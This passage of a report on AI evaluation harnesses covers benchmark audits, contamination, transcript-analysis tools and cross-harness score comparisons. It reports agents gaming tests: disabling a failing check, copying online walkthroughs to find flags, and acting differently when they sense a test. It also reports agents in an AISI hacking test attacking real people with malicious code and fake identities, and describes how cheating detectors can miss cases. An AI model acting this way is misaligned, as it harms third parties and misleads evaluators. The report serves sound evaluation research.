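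Another port can produce a different score if the tester changes one setting. The Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark, or 3CB, runs each hacking challenge ten times and counts it as solved if any attempt succeeds. The port does the same by default, but Inspect Evals' *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* warns that a tester who changes only the number of attempts gets Inspect's usual average instead. For a model with a 10% chance of solving each challenge per attempt, that average would be about 10%, compared with about 65% under the original rule with ten attempts.

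### An audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports an audit of all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, which gave 249 (34.1%).

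OpenAI found four main kinds of fault. Some tests were too strict and rejected working solutions for lacking a detail that the instructions never mentioned. Some instructions left out requirements that the tests enforced, and others pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. These three faults usually lower scores. Other tests checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass, which raises scores. The engineers chose this last fault as the main one in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents chose it in 4.1%.

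The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The top score means the model solved about 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 were sound. The model must therefore have passed at least 105 broken tasks, or at least 56 by the agents' count. It may have guessed or remembered the missing details, or the tests may have been too easy to pass. Subtracting the broken tasks from the total would not be enough to correct a score, because some of them were counted as solved.

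OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation after the audit. The LessWrong post, published the day after the original announcement, reported an audit of 100 random tasks that found many lenient tests. Outsiders could report the problem early because the tasks were public, but OpenAI still took more than four months to change its advice. Many results from those months, including several of the scaffold comparisons above, depend on the flawed tasks.

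OpenAI sells coding models, so it has an interest in how such tests make them look. Its counts also cover only tasks that the filter flagged, and the filter may have missed some. But other benchmarks have problems too. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used AI to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major issues in 25.7%. The rate was 13.2% in mathematics, where answers are often single numbers, and 42.2% in safety and alignment, the highest of any field. An AI auditor can raise false alarms, especially where good answers are hard to define, so the method may explain part of the difference between fields.

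*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) checked only runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. It found that 15.3% of these failure verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). Most errors came from scorers that rejected acceptable work, and the rest came from broken tasks, such as one that depended on a search engine that no longer existed.

### METR's corrections to its own tasks

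Organisations that maintain their own tasks also find errors in them. When METR released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. Of the updated tasks, 27 had a new definition, 13 had a new estimate of how long a person would take, and 13 had both. In total, METR removed or redefined 55 of its 170 original tasks, almost a third.

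METR generally made these changes because a description was confusing, the scoring function had errors, or a model could easily get a good score without doing the intended work. The added tasks came from HCAST, an existing collection. METR had left them out of its original study, but they had since passed its quality checks. They helped raise the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

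With the new suite, GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Since 2023, time horizons had doubled about every 131 days by the new estimates, compared with 165 days by the old ones. METR attributed most of the changes to the tasks and to random variation between runs, and only a small part to its move to Inspect.

METR did not report how much of this came from corrections and how much from new tasks. It thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the revised suite measures something slightly different. The new estimates mostly lie within the old margins of error, but the revision still suggests that an organisation's choice of tasks can affect its conclusions more than its choice of harness does.

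### Answers that models have already seen

A public task can also become useless even if it contains no errors. If its answer is online, a model may have learned it in training, which would inflate the model's score for every organisation that runs the task. Blocking internet access stops a model from looking up answers during the test, as some agents did in CAISI's evaluations, but it doesn't remove answers the model has already learned.

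OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether models remember the benchmark's 500 tasks, which come from real repairs to open-source software. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns, trying different approaches to make them reveal what they remembered. All three reproduced parts of the original repair or the task description for some tasks. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini recalled the details of one repair when given only the task's identification number.

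GPT-5 had seen the answers and could have revealed them in its questions. OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for this, then reviewed those cases by hand. The cases show that the models had seen some tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores.

A model's memory of its training data is especially useful when a test is unfair. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the test requires a function called get_annotation, although the instructions never mention that name. A good programmer would almost certainly fail, but a model that had seen the original fix could pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one it recalled the name of a required setting from the software's release notes. Removing unfair tasks therefore reduces the advantage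 of having seen the answers.

### Tests that look like tests

A model that has never seen a question may still recognise that it is in a test, and may behave better as a result. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) sorts the clues into four kinds: a typical format, such as multiple choice; artificial details, such as an invented website; a well-known benchmark that the model remembers; and a situation from which the model can infer that somebody is testing it. As the title indicates, larger models depend less on format and more on context.

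A shared task suite gives every tester the same formats, invented details and famous questions. If a model refuses a dangerous request because it recognises the benchmark, the developer and the institute may both conclude that it is safe. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) describes earlier research in which test-like wording, such as a notice that someone would review the model's reasoning, changed models' refusal rates and answer lengths without necessarily improving their performance.

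Inspect adds its own standard wording to many questions, such as instructions for presenting a multiple-choice answer. No published study appears to have tested whether this wording is itself a clue. Researchers could test this by comparing a model's behaviour on the same questions with Inspect's standard prompts and with reworded ones. If larger models do rely more on context, rewording the prompts alone may make little difference to their behaviour.

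### Private task suites

An organisation can avoid some of these problems by writing its own tasks and keeping them secret. CAISI did this with PortBench, its code-translation test. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI reported results on PortBench alongside those on the public SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
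| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

The four models score within eight points of each other on the public test but are spread over 37 points on the private one. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 looked about as capable as leading models from two months earlier. On CAISI's wider set, which included PortBench and other tests DeepSeek had not reported, it looked eight months behind.

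The figures don't show that the weaker models had memorised the public answers, because PortBench involves different work and awards partial credit, and the public test may be too easy to separate these models. The pattern is also not specific to DeepSeek, since GPT-5.4 mini drops by about as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI ran PortBench with Inspect and the standard ReAct agent, but the result does not depend on the public tasks' answers or errors.

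Because PortBench is private, nobody outside CAISI can audit it as OpenAI and others audited SWE-Bench Pro. Private tasks can have serious faults too. CAISI keeps its own version of CVE-Bench, in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw. CAISI reviewed its transcripts and found that several models had passed some tasks without exploiting the intended flaw. GPT-4o, for example, crashed a server by flooding it with random data.

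The instructions for the same benchmark were also ambiguous. They told models not to look up additional information about the flaw, but CAISI thought it reasonable to download the target software's source code. A model that took the rule literally would have been at a disadvantage. CAISI rewrote the rule to allow the download, and its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends that benchmark developers publish such rules so that every tester applies the same ones. For secret tests, it suggests releasing data on a representative sample of tasks, so that outsiders can look for faults while the remaining answers stay out of training data.

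## Shared sandboxes, logs and transcript tools

When a score looks wrong, evaluators usually read the transcript to find out why. A model that fails a hacking task gets the same score whether it lacked the skill, refused, or couldn't start a tool. Two models with similar scores can also behave quite differently. UK AISI points out that one may be more likely to take disruptive actions or misreport its progress.

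The harness that produces the score also writes the transcript, so adding a second reviewer may not correct for a logging error. Suppose an agent's command returned a password and the harness failed to record the output. When the agent then logged in, a reviewer might suspect that it had guessed the password or cheated, and a second reviewer with the same log would probably suspect the same thing.

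### What an Inspect log keeps and how people read it

An Inspect log records messages, scores and settings, as well as events that affect what an agent can do. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis tool of the same name that extracts several of these events, including messages and approvals from human operators. It also extracts compactions, in which the scaffold shortens a long conversation to free up space. A compaction may explain why an agent repeats work it did an hour earlier.

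Some information never reaches the log. For example, the log may contain only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. Inspect's developers have also fixed gaps in what it records. Pilditch and colleagues caution that a missing record does not prove that an event didn't happen.

A person can read a handful of runs in a log viewer, which displays the messages and tool calls in order. The UK institute and Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout for analysing thousands of runs. It applies scanners, functions that look for a particular thing in a transcript and return a result. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists ready-made scanners for refusals, signs that a model knows it is in a test, and calls to tools that aren't available. If a scanner shows that a model keeps calling a missing tool, the tester can add the tool and run the test again.

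The institute recommends reading some transcripts by hand before designing a scanner, then checking the scanner's results against known answers. One person can easily check whether a piece of code is valid, but whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgement, so testers may need several people to label the same examples.

Reading transcripts can considerably change how evaluators interpret a score. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) investigates why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 points lower than the older GPT-5 Codex on a test of command-line work. Transluce repeated the test, found a gap of 11.4 points and compared the transcripts with Docent, its own analysis tool. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of its runs, compared with 29% for the older one, and the prompt didn't mention a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of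 time, the newer model led by 7 points. The time limit therefore probably explains the newer model's lower score, but this comparison leaves out many slow tasks, so it doesn't show that the newer model is better overall.

### How CAISI found cheating

CAISI's review system, built on Inspect, used language models as reviewers because there were too many transcripts to read by hand. For each run, CAISI gave the reviewers the transcript, the original score and information about the intended solution. It also gave them a rubric of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples and an "other" category for anything new. For each suspected case, the reviewers rated their confidence from 1 to 10, explained their reasons and listed the relevant messages. CAISI used three reviewer models and reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5. People then checked every reported case in which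 cheating had succeeded.

The 40 Cybench challenges come from past hacking competitions, and many have walkthroughs online. CAISI found three cases of GPT-5 and one of o3 solving a challenge by finding a solution online. In one case, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for text in the format of a flag and submitted what it found. Agents also found a flag in a configuration file that CAISI had accidentally left accessible. Many models tried to guess flags from the wording of the challenge, but none succeeded.

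On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found that o3 had looked up newer versions of the code for two tasks, and that o4-mini had passed five tasks with changes that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the software. In one, it disabled the check that was failing. CAISI ran 498 tasks once per model, so removing those five successes would lower o4-mini's score by one percentage point. The effect can be larger on a small benchmark. On CAISI's 15 CVE-Bench tasks, one false success would add almost seven percentage points if the model tried each task once.

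CAISI warns that its system may have missed some cheating. Checking the flagged runs by hand removes false alarms, but to estimate how many cases were missed, people would have to read a sample of the runs that the reviewer models cleared. In July 2026, AISI also reported finding cheating in all of its own cyber capability evaluations.

CAISI recommends that evaluators work together on shared practices and tools for reviewing transcripts. According to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI contributed its lessons to a joint paper with the UK institute and other evaluators, and helped Scout's developers decide which features to build. Smaller organisations can therefore use methods they could hardly have developed alone. But if both government institutes adopt the same scanners, they may overlook the same kinds of cheating.

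### Transect and a run of almost 13 million tokens

The UK institute released Transect in October 2026 for runs too long for a person to read in full. Transect builds on Scout and uses two kinds of scanner. Structural scanners extract recorded facts, such as token counts, without calling a model. Judged scanners use a language model to label what the agent was doing. Transect puts the results on one timeline, where a reviewer can go from any label to the passage it is based on.

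Pilditch and colleagues demonstrated Transect on a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to carry out a machine-learning project and write a research paper. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in work that the main agent delegated to 79 subagents. Transect can import records from OpenClaw, the agent program used for the run, as well as Inspect logs.

The agent began with a long stretch of mostly sorting out permissions and tools, often with help from a human operator. Writing and reviewing the paper later took about three quarters of the tokens spent on new work. The judge labelled only two of the main agent's 580 outputs as forming a hypothesis. Pilditch and colleagues suggest that the agent may have formed few hypotheses, or that the scanner may have missed some because it gave each output only one label.

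Other findings depended less on a model's judgement. Pilditch and colleagues checked the agent's references against three public databases and could not confirm 18 of 46, compared with 4 of 69 in a human-written paper on the same question. A missing entry does not prove that the agent invented a reference, but reviewers can use missing entries to decide which references to check.

Pilditch and colleagues warn that model-assisted analysis lets analysts choose the judge model, the rubric, the amount of text to label at a time and the statistics, and that a series of reasonable choices can produce a finding nobody else can reproduce. Suppose three reviewers rate their confidence that an agent cheated at 7, 6 and 1. The average is 4.7, so the case would not count as cheating under CAISI's rule, but it would under a majority vote with the same threshold of 5. An analyst who tried both rules and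 reported only one could make cheating look rarer or more common.

Transect reduces this problem by storing the judging settings and the individual answers, so another organisation can re-examine them. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) describes a similar approach for Docent. Coding agents that analyse transcripts can misread data or pick examples that support a misleading conclusion, and these mistakes are not visible in the final output. Transluce therefore lets people check each step of the analysis.

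### Shared records and similar judges

Because Transect builds on Scout, an error in how Scout converts a log can carry over to Transect, while an error in one of Transect's own scanners would affect only that scanner's users.

Better analysis can't make up for missing records. In the demonstration, Transect found 922 cases in which one agent read a file another had written, but the reason was unclear in 558 of them. Pilditch and colleagues suggest that harnesses record what an agent read and which version of the file it used.

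The judge in the demonstration was Claude Opus 4.7, the same model as the agent. It labelled each output five times and gave 82% of them the same research label every time. The labels were therefore fairly stable, but if Opus 4.7 tends to mislabel a certain kind of planning as reflection, it could do so all five times. CAISI's three reviewer models offer more protection against such errors, though leading models from different companies often make the same grading errors. Pilditch and colleagues say that checking whether the labels are correct would require independent labels from human experts.

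Transect's default settings can affect every user too, and Pilditch and colleagues have not shown that they are the best choices. If an agent tried a task several times and the user doesn't choose an attempt, Transect analyses the earliest successful one. An agent that solved the task honestly on its first try and cheated on its fourth would appear honest. The built-in scanner for an agent's activities also gives the judge no more than 300 characters from each message excerpt, so two organisations using different judge models could still miss the same important sentence near the end.

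By default, Transect also has a model review some of the labels. Unless the user chooses another model, this is the same judge model that assigned them. The reviewing model receives the earlier label before giving its own, so its agreement is weak evidence that the label is right.

### Sandboxes and internet access

A sandbox's settings determine which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. CAISI allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install the software they needed, which also let o3 look up newer code. A sandbox can also contain clues about who is running the test. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in a sandbox on its research platform had named the institute and identified one of the human operators, despite countermeasures. If several organisations used a sandbox with clues like these, a model could recognise a test at any of them.

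Internet access led to a serious incident in 2026. On 28 July, the UK institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a system used for a hacking test. The institute's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious actions, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

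The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' misuse filters, both of which it described as common practice in testing. The agents did not break out of the sandbox. In some runs, a badly configured prompt also made the task appear unsolvable within the rules. The institute did not attribute the incident to Inspect.

The first warning came from general security monitoring rather than the transcripts. Staff then scanned the transcripts automatically and reviewed them manually to find the other cases. Records from outside the harness can therefore expose behaviour that nobody has yet looked for in the logs. The runs also influenced one another, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Testers normally treat separate runs as independent when they calculate uncertainty, but that assumption fails if agents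 can communicate through the internet.

A day after the UK institute discovered its incident, the evaluator Irregular told OpenAI about another. Irregular had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In one test, a target's made-up name matched a real web address, and the model attacked the real site. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes most of the problems it found to internet access controls. The UK institute had allowed access on purpose and Irregular by mistake, so a single faulty default would not explain both incidents.

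The UK's AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. It had tightened controls on internet access, introduced monitoring during runs and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. Its staff must now justify internet access for a test instead of allowing it by default.

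Stricter defaults can make a test less realistic. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. If a shared sandbox blocked all internet access by default, every tester who kept that setting might underestimate what a model could do online.

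## What happens when the same test runs on two harnesses

When engineers don't know what a program's output should be, they can check it by giving the same input to a second program that does the same job and investigating any difference. This method, called differential testing, suits evaluation harnesses because nobody knows a new model's true score before testing it. Zhao and colleagues point out that without an independent reference, a harness's output is treated as correct by default. They recommend that developers compare separate implementations of a metric before each release.

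Two harnesses can give the same language model different scores even if neither has a bug, because a model may answer the same question differently on two runs. Testers therefore have to judge whether a gap between scores is larger than chance would produce.

Comparing the results question by question makes this much easier. Suppose a model gets 126 of 200 questions right on harness A (63%) and 114 on harness B (57%). The standard error of the difference between two separate samples of this size is about 4.9 points, so a six-point gap could easily be chance. But both harnesses ran the same questions. Suppose the model was right only on A for 16 questions and right only on B for 4, with the same result on the other 180. A paired test looks only at the 20 questions that differ:

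z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here b is 16 and c is 4, so z is about 2.7. If neither harness favoured the model, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The same six-point gap is now worth investigating, but testers can only know this if they have the score for each question.

### The 2024 pilot on Llama 3.1 405B

In October and November 2024, the safety institutes of the US, the UK and Singapore jointly tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. The US institute is now CAISI. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), a group of government testing bodies, describes the exercise as a proof of concept. The institutes wanted to learn how to test together, so it didn't matter that some of the benchmarks were too easy for the model. They used two harnesses, Inspect and Singapore's open-source toolkit Moonshot. The published account does not specify which institute used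 which.

On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same examples. Yet the results differed by more than five percentage points. The institutes shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and debugged the code. They traced the gap to differences in how they extracted the answer from the model's text and how many tokens they allowed for its reasoning. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the UK's 94.8% and the US's 96.4%.

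Both differences can make a capable model look weak, because the code can't grade an answer that was cut off and may misread one in an unexpected format, such as "$1,250 a month". GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions, so if Singapore ran all of them, the correction added about 83 right answers. More than 60% of the model's apparent errors came from the test set-up.

The institutes credit the discovery to this joint debugging and do not claim that using two platforms exposed the problem. Testers can set different token limits or extract answers differently within a single harness, so two institutes that both used Inspect but configured the test separately could have found the same gap. If all three had run one shared task file with Singapore's original settings, they would probably all have reported about 90% and had no reason to look further.

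The gap on SQuAD 2.0 had a different origin. This test checks whether a model can answer questions about a passage and recognise when the passage doesn't contain the answer. The institutes deliberately used different prompts to see how much they mattered:

| Institute | Examples given | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
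| US | 0 | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

The US institute had spent extra time improving its prompt, and its score was 9.4 points above the UK's. The scores describe the same model under different conditions, so there was no bug to fix. The 4.2-point gap between the UK and Singapore may come from Singapore's four examples, but the two institutes may also have used different harnesses, and these results can't separate the two effects. Only the US ran the third benchmark, a multilingual test called MMMLU, so there was no second score to compare.

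### What the later joint exercises could reveal

For the hacking tests in the next exercise, in February 2025, the institutes agreed on the prompts in advance and used only Inspect. The UK ran Cybench and a benchmark from France on the open model Mistral Large, and the other members studied the transcripts in Inspect. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this made review faster than in November and saved time that members might otherwise have spent reconciling their interpretations. But with a single set of runs on one harness, the institutes had no second score that could reveal an error in Inspect.

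Another part of the exercise tested how well two open models' safeguards worked in ten languages. Singapore ran these tests on Moonshot. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Japan and Australia then repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings but slightly different software or hardware for running the models, to see whether this changed the results. Neither the summary nor the methodological findings give the size of any effect.

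In the multilingual tests, people in each country also judged the models' answers, which provided a check from outside the software. In one set of 400 Japanese responses, annotators found 81 unacceptable, and the grading model had caught only 41 of them. The grading model often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. A second harness with the same grading model and prompt would probably have missed most of the same cases. The annotators could see the automatic verdicts, which may have influenced them, so the real disagreement could be larger. In the third exercise, the organisers kept those verdicts off the main annotation sheet.

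That exercise tested AI agents in July 2025. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia all ran models for the hacking tests, using CAISI's version of Cybench and the agents that came with it. The UK institute suggested code that translated the models' messages and tool calls into Inspect's format. If this code had dropped part of a tool call, everyone who used it would have recorded the same weak performance.

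The three teams began with common baseline settings, then changed one setting at a time. A shared harness is useful for this because it makes a change in the score easier to attribute to the changed setting. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no additional successes. One of the two models did worse at higher temperatures. The full report identifies it as Model E, but UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same work, calls it Model F, so one of the two accounts must have the labels swapped.

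Reading the transcripts revealed faults that comparing scores would probably have missed. In one task from Intercode, another set of hacking challenges, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A faithful port to another harness would have contained the same error. In another task, the agents could not download a file that the testers could open in an ordinary browser, and both models failed all ten attempts.

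A keyword search of the Intercode transcripts found signs of such environment problems in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Some of these attempts may have failed for other reasons, and UK AISI notes that the tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the problems may have lowered the scores.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined who did what in all three exercises. Each time, the leading institutes ran the models and built the analysis tools. Australia ran independent tests in both later exercises, while Canada and Kenya have no documented model runs in any of the three. The paper found no later published exercise, so the 2024 pilot appears to be the only published case in which safety institutes used two harnesses on the same model and reconciled conflicting scores.

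### METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect

METR's comparison of Vivaria and Inspect is more controlled because one organisation ran both. It tested five models on both harnesses with the tasks from its original suite. The table gives each model's time horizon:

| Model | Vivaria (minutes) | Inspect (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
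| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

Three estimates fell on Inspect and two rose. All the Inspect estimates were within the margins of error of the Vivaria ones, but this is weak evidence that the harnesses were equivalent. The Vivaria margin for Opus 4.5 ran from 104 to 1,285 minutes, so an estimate half as long as Vivaria's would still have fallen within it. METR explains that the margins include uncertainty about which tasks happened to be in the suite. Both harnesses ran the same tasks, so the margins are too wide for this comparison.

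METR also compared each model's scores task by task with a paired t-test. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on Vivaria. The other three models showed no significant difference, even though Sonnet 4.5's time horizon had changed by 42 minutes. This can happen because METR calculates the time horizon from a curve fitted to all the tasks. Different results on a few long tasks can move the curve considerably but hardly change the average score.

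METR took the results for GPT-4o and o3 as reasonable evidence that these models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts. The models performed slightly better with the scaffold in Vivaria. METR did not identify why, so the comparison measures the effect of the whole move between harnesses, including any change in the scaffold. METR later tested the choice of scaffold separately, using Claude Code and Codex.

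Averaged over the models, 51 tasks had higher scores on Vivaria and 31 on Inspect. If neither harness had an advantage, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, assuming the tasks were independent. METR thinks the better results of GPT-4o and o3 on Vivaria probably explain the imbalance. Only three tasks individually showed a significant difference, which could easily happen by chance among so many tasks. METR also examined the tasks with unusually large differences and found no systematic pattern, whereas a serious fault in one of Inspect's tools would probably have lowered the scores of a recognisable group of tasks.

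The differences almost disappeared when METR ran three of the models on its new suite:

| Model | Vivaria, new suite (minutes) | Inspect, new suite (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, Vivaria led by 16 minutes on the old suite but trailed by 3 minutes on the new one. Of the new suite's 228 tasks, 102 came unchanged from the old suite, so a lasting advantage for Vivaria should have appeared in the new results too. The earlier difference may have come from tasks that METR later revised or removed. It may also have been partly chance, even though it was statistically significant.

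The figures for o3 support METR's conclusion that the change of harness explains little of the revision in its estimates. Changing the tasks first, while still using Vivaria, raised the model's time horizon from 94 to 116 minutes, and changing the harness then added 3 more. Changing the harness first lowered the time horizon by 16 minutes, and changing the tasks then raised it by 41. The tasks had the larger effect in both cases, but the effect of the harness depended on which tasks METR used.

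The evidence for other models is less direct. Neither comparison of the harnesses included GPT-5, whose estimate rose the most. METR was still confident enough in the harnesses' similarity that its new estimates include two older models, which it had tested only on Vivaria before their developer retired them.

### One harness, several inference backends

Two testers can also get different scores because they use different inference backends, the programs that load a model and generate its text. Testers can choose the backend for an open model, but the company that offers a closed model, such as GPT-5, chooses it for them. One harness may support several backends, and two harnesses may use the same one.

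In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) measured how much the choice of inference backend affects benchmark results. They ran five open models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on five backends and compared the results with those from a sixth, Hugging Face's Transformers. The four benchmarks covered mathematics, science, factual knowledge and programming. They kept the model weights, prompts and type of graphics processor the same. The models always chose the most likely next token, which removes most of the usual randomness, and the results were averaged over 12 runs.

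The GSM8K results show how much the effect varied between models. The last column gives the difference between the highest and lowest scores on all six backends:

| Model | Transformers | Ollama | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% | 90.8% | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2% | 74.3% | 10.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 91.7% | 91.8% | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 78.5% | 61.9% | 16.6 |
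| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 94.4% | 94.0% | 0.4 |

Across all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the median gap was about 3.3 points. The order of the models usually stayed the same because most of their scores were far apart. But on the science test GPQA, DeepSeek scored half a point above Qwen3 4B with one backend and 2.5 points below it with Transformers. The test has only 198 questions, so each one is worth about half a point.

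Pape and colleagues traced the largest gaps to hidden defaults in Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. Ollama added a start-of-text marker to prompts that were already complete. Removing the marker raised Llama's GSM8K score by 8.3 points and DeepSeek's by 7.4. Ollama also penalized repetition, which can hurt a model that has to repeat numbers while solving a math problem. Switching the penalty off raised DeepSeek's score by 11.7 points.

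Smaller differences remained after the researchers matched the settings. Computers round numbers during calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different results. If two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, a small rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too. No single optimisation consistently raised or lowered scores.

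The difference in total scores often understated how many answers had changed. DeepSeek gave a different final answer on Ollama than on Transformers for 27.4% of the GSM8K questions, although the scores differed by only 16.6 points. Some answers changed from wrong to right, which offset part of the loss, and others changed from one wrong answer to another. Two backends could therefore get the same score while answering quite different sets of questions correctly, so Pape and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the score for each question to let others run paired tests.

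The backend also affected a safety test, in which DeepSeek's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards) varied by 8.9 percentage points. An institute and a company could therefore test the same open model with the same harness but different backends and disagree about how easy it is to misuse.

*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of the backend from the effect of its settings. The researchers tested three models with about a billion parameters each on five backends and six benchmarks, first with all settings matched and no randomness, then with random sampling, and finally with each backend's defaults. The backend accounted for roughly 39% of the variation seen with default settings. Random sampling and different defaults accounted for the rest, though this division is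 approximate because the effects can interact. By default, vLLM stopped after 16 new tokens and the Hugging Face tools after 20, while Ollama had no limit.

Two of the programs were wrappers that used the same engine as the reference. With randomness removed, the scores from one of them, a Hugging Face tool, were identical to the reference scores. This is little evidence that the scores were right, since both programs used the same loaded model and most of the same code. The other wrapper, LangChain, handled prompts differently and changed the scores of Llama 3.2 1B by an average of 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1, despite using the same engine.

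Neither study included the large models that safety institutes usually worry about most, so the size of the effect on those models is uncertain. But the causes, such as a hidden prompt change or a low output limit, could affect a model of any size.

Users have also reported in issue trackers that scores differ widely between backends. Zhao and colleagues describe a case in LM Eval. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, Llama 2 7B scored 0.615 with vLLM and 0.070 with a Hugging Face backend. The two backends handled tokenisation (splitting text into tokens) and text generation in incompatible ways. Both runs used the same harness, so the user would have learned nothing from installing a second harness with the same backend.

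In another case, users got different scores for the same model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, depending on whether they ran it in OpenCompass or LM Eval. The scores differed because the two harnesses used different prompt templates and scoring rules, which users could discover only by comparing the harnesses. Neither case shows how often such gaps occur.

### What agreement and a gap can show

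When two harnesses give similar scores, a large error in only one of them is less likely. For example, METR's results on the new suite make it unlikely that moving to Inspect had a large effect on the time horizons of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or o3. This evidence applies only to the parts of Inspect that METR's tasks used. The faults fixed in Inspect's multiple-choice and text-comparison scorers would probably not have affected tasks with their own scoring functions.

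Two harnesses can also agree when the same error affects both, such as a wrong answer key or a hosting service that cuts off long answers. Their totals can match even when only one harness has an error, if that error makes some right answers wrong and as many wrong answers right.

If two harnesses produce scores that differ by more than chance would explain, the tests differed in some way that affected the result, but this doesn't necessarily mean that either harness has a bug. On GSM8K, the institutes found a problem and corrected Singapore's score. On SQuAD 2.0, all the scores were reasonable but measured different things, because one institute wanted to know what the model could do with a carefully written prompt and the others used simple instructions.

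The size of the scores also doesn't show which harness is right. Singapore's lower score on GSM8K was misleading, but a higher score can be wrong too if a scorer accepts bad answers. Pape and colleagues found that one backend, LMDeploy, chose arbitrarily when two next tokens were exactly tied. When they made it break ties the same way as the reference, DeepSeek's GPQA score fell by 3.5 points, though neither way of breaking ties is more correct. Masoudian and colleagues likewise note that their reference backend is a basis for comparison, not a source of true scores.

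Accepting the score that most harnesses produce is not a safe solution either. It would have worked in the GSM8K pilot, where the outlying score was the one that needed correcting, but it gives the wrong result if two of three harnesses contain the same faulty grading code.

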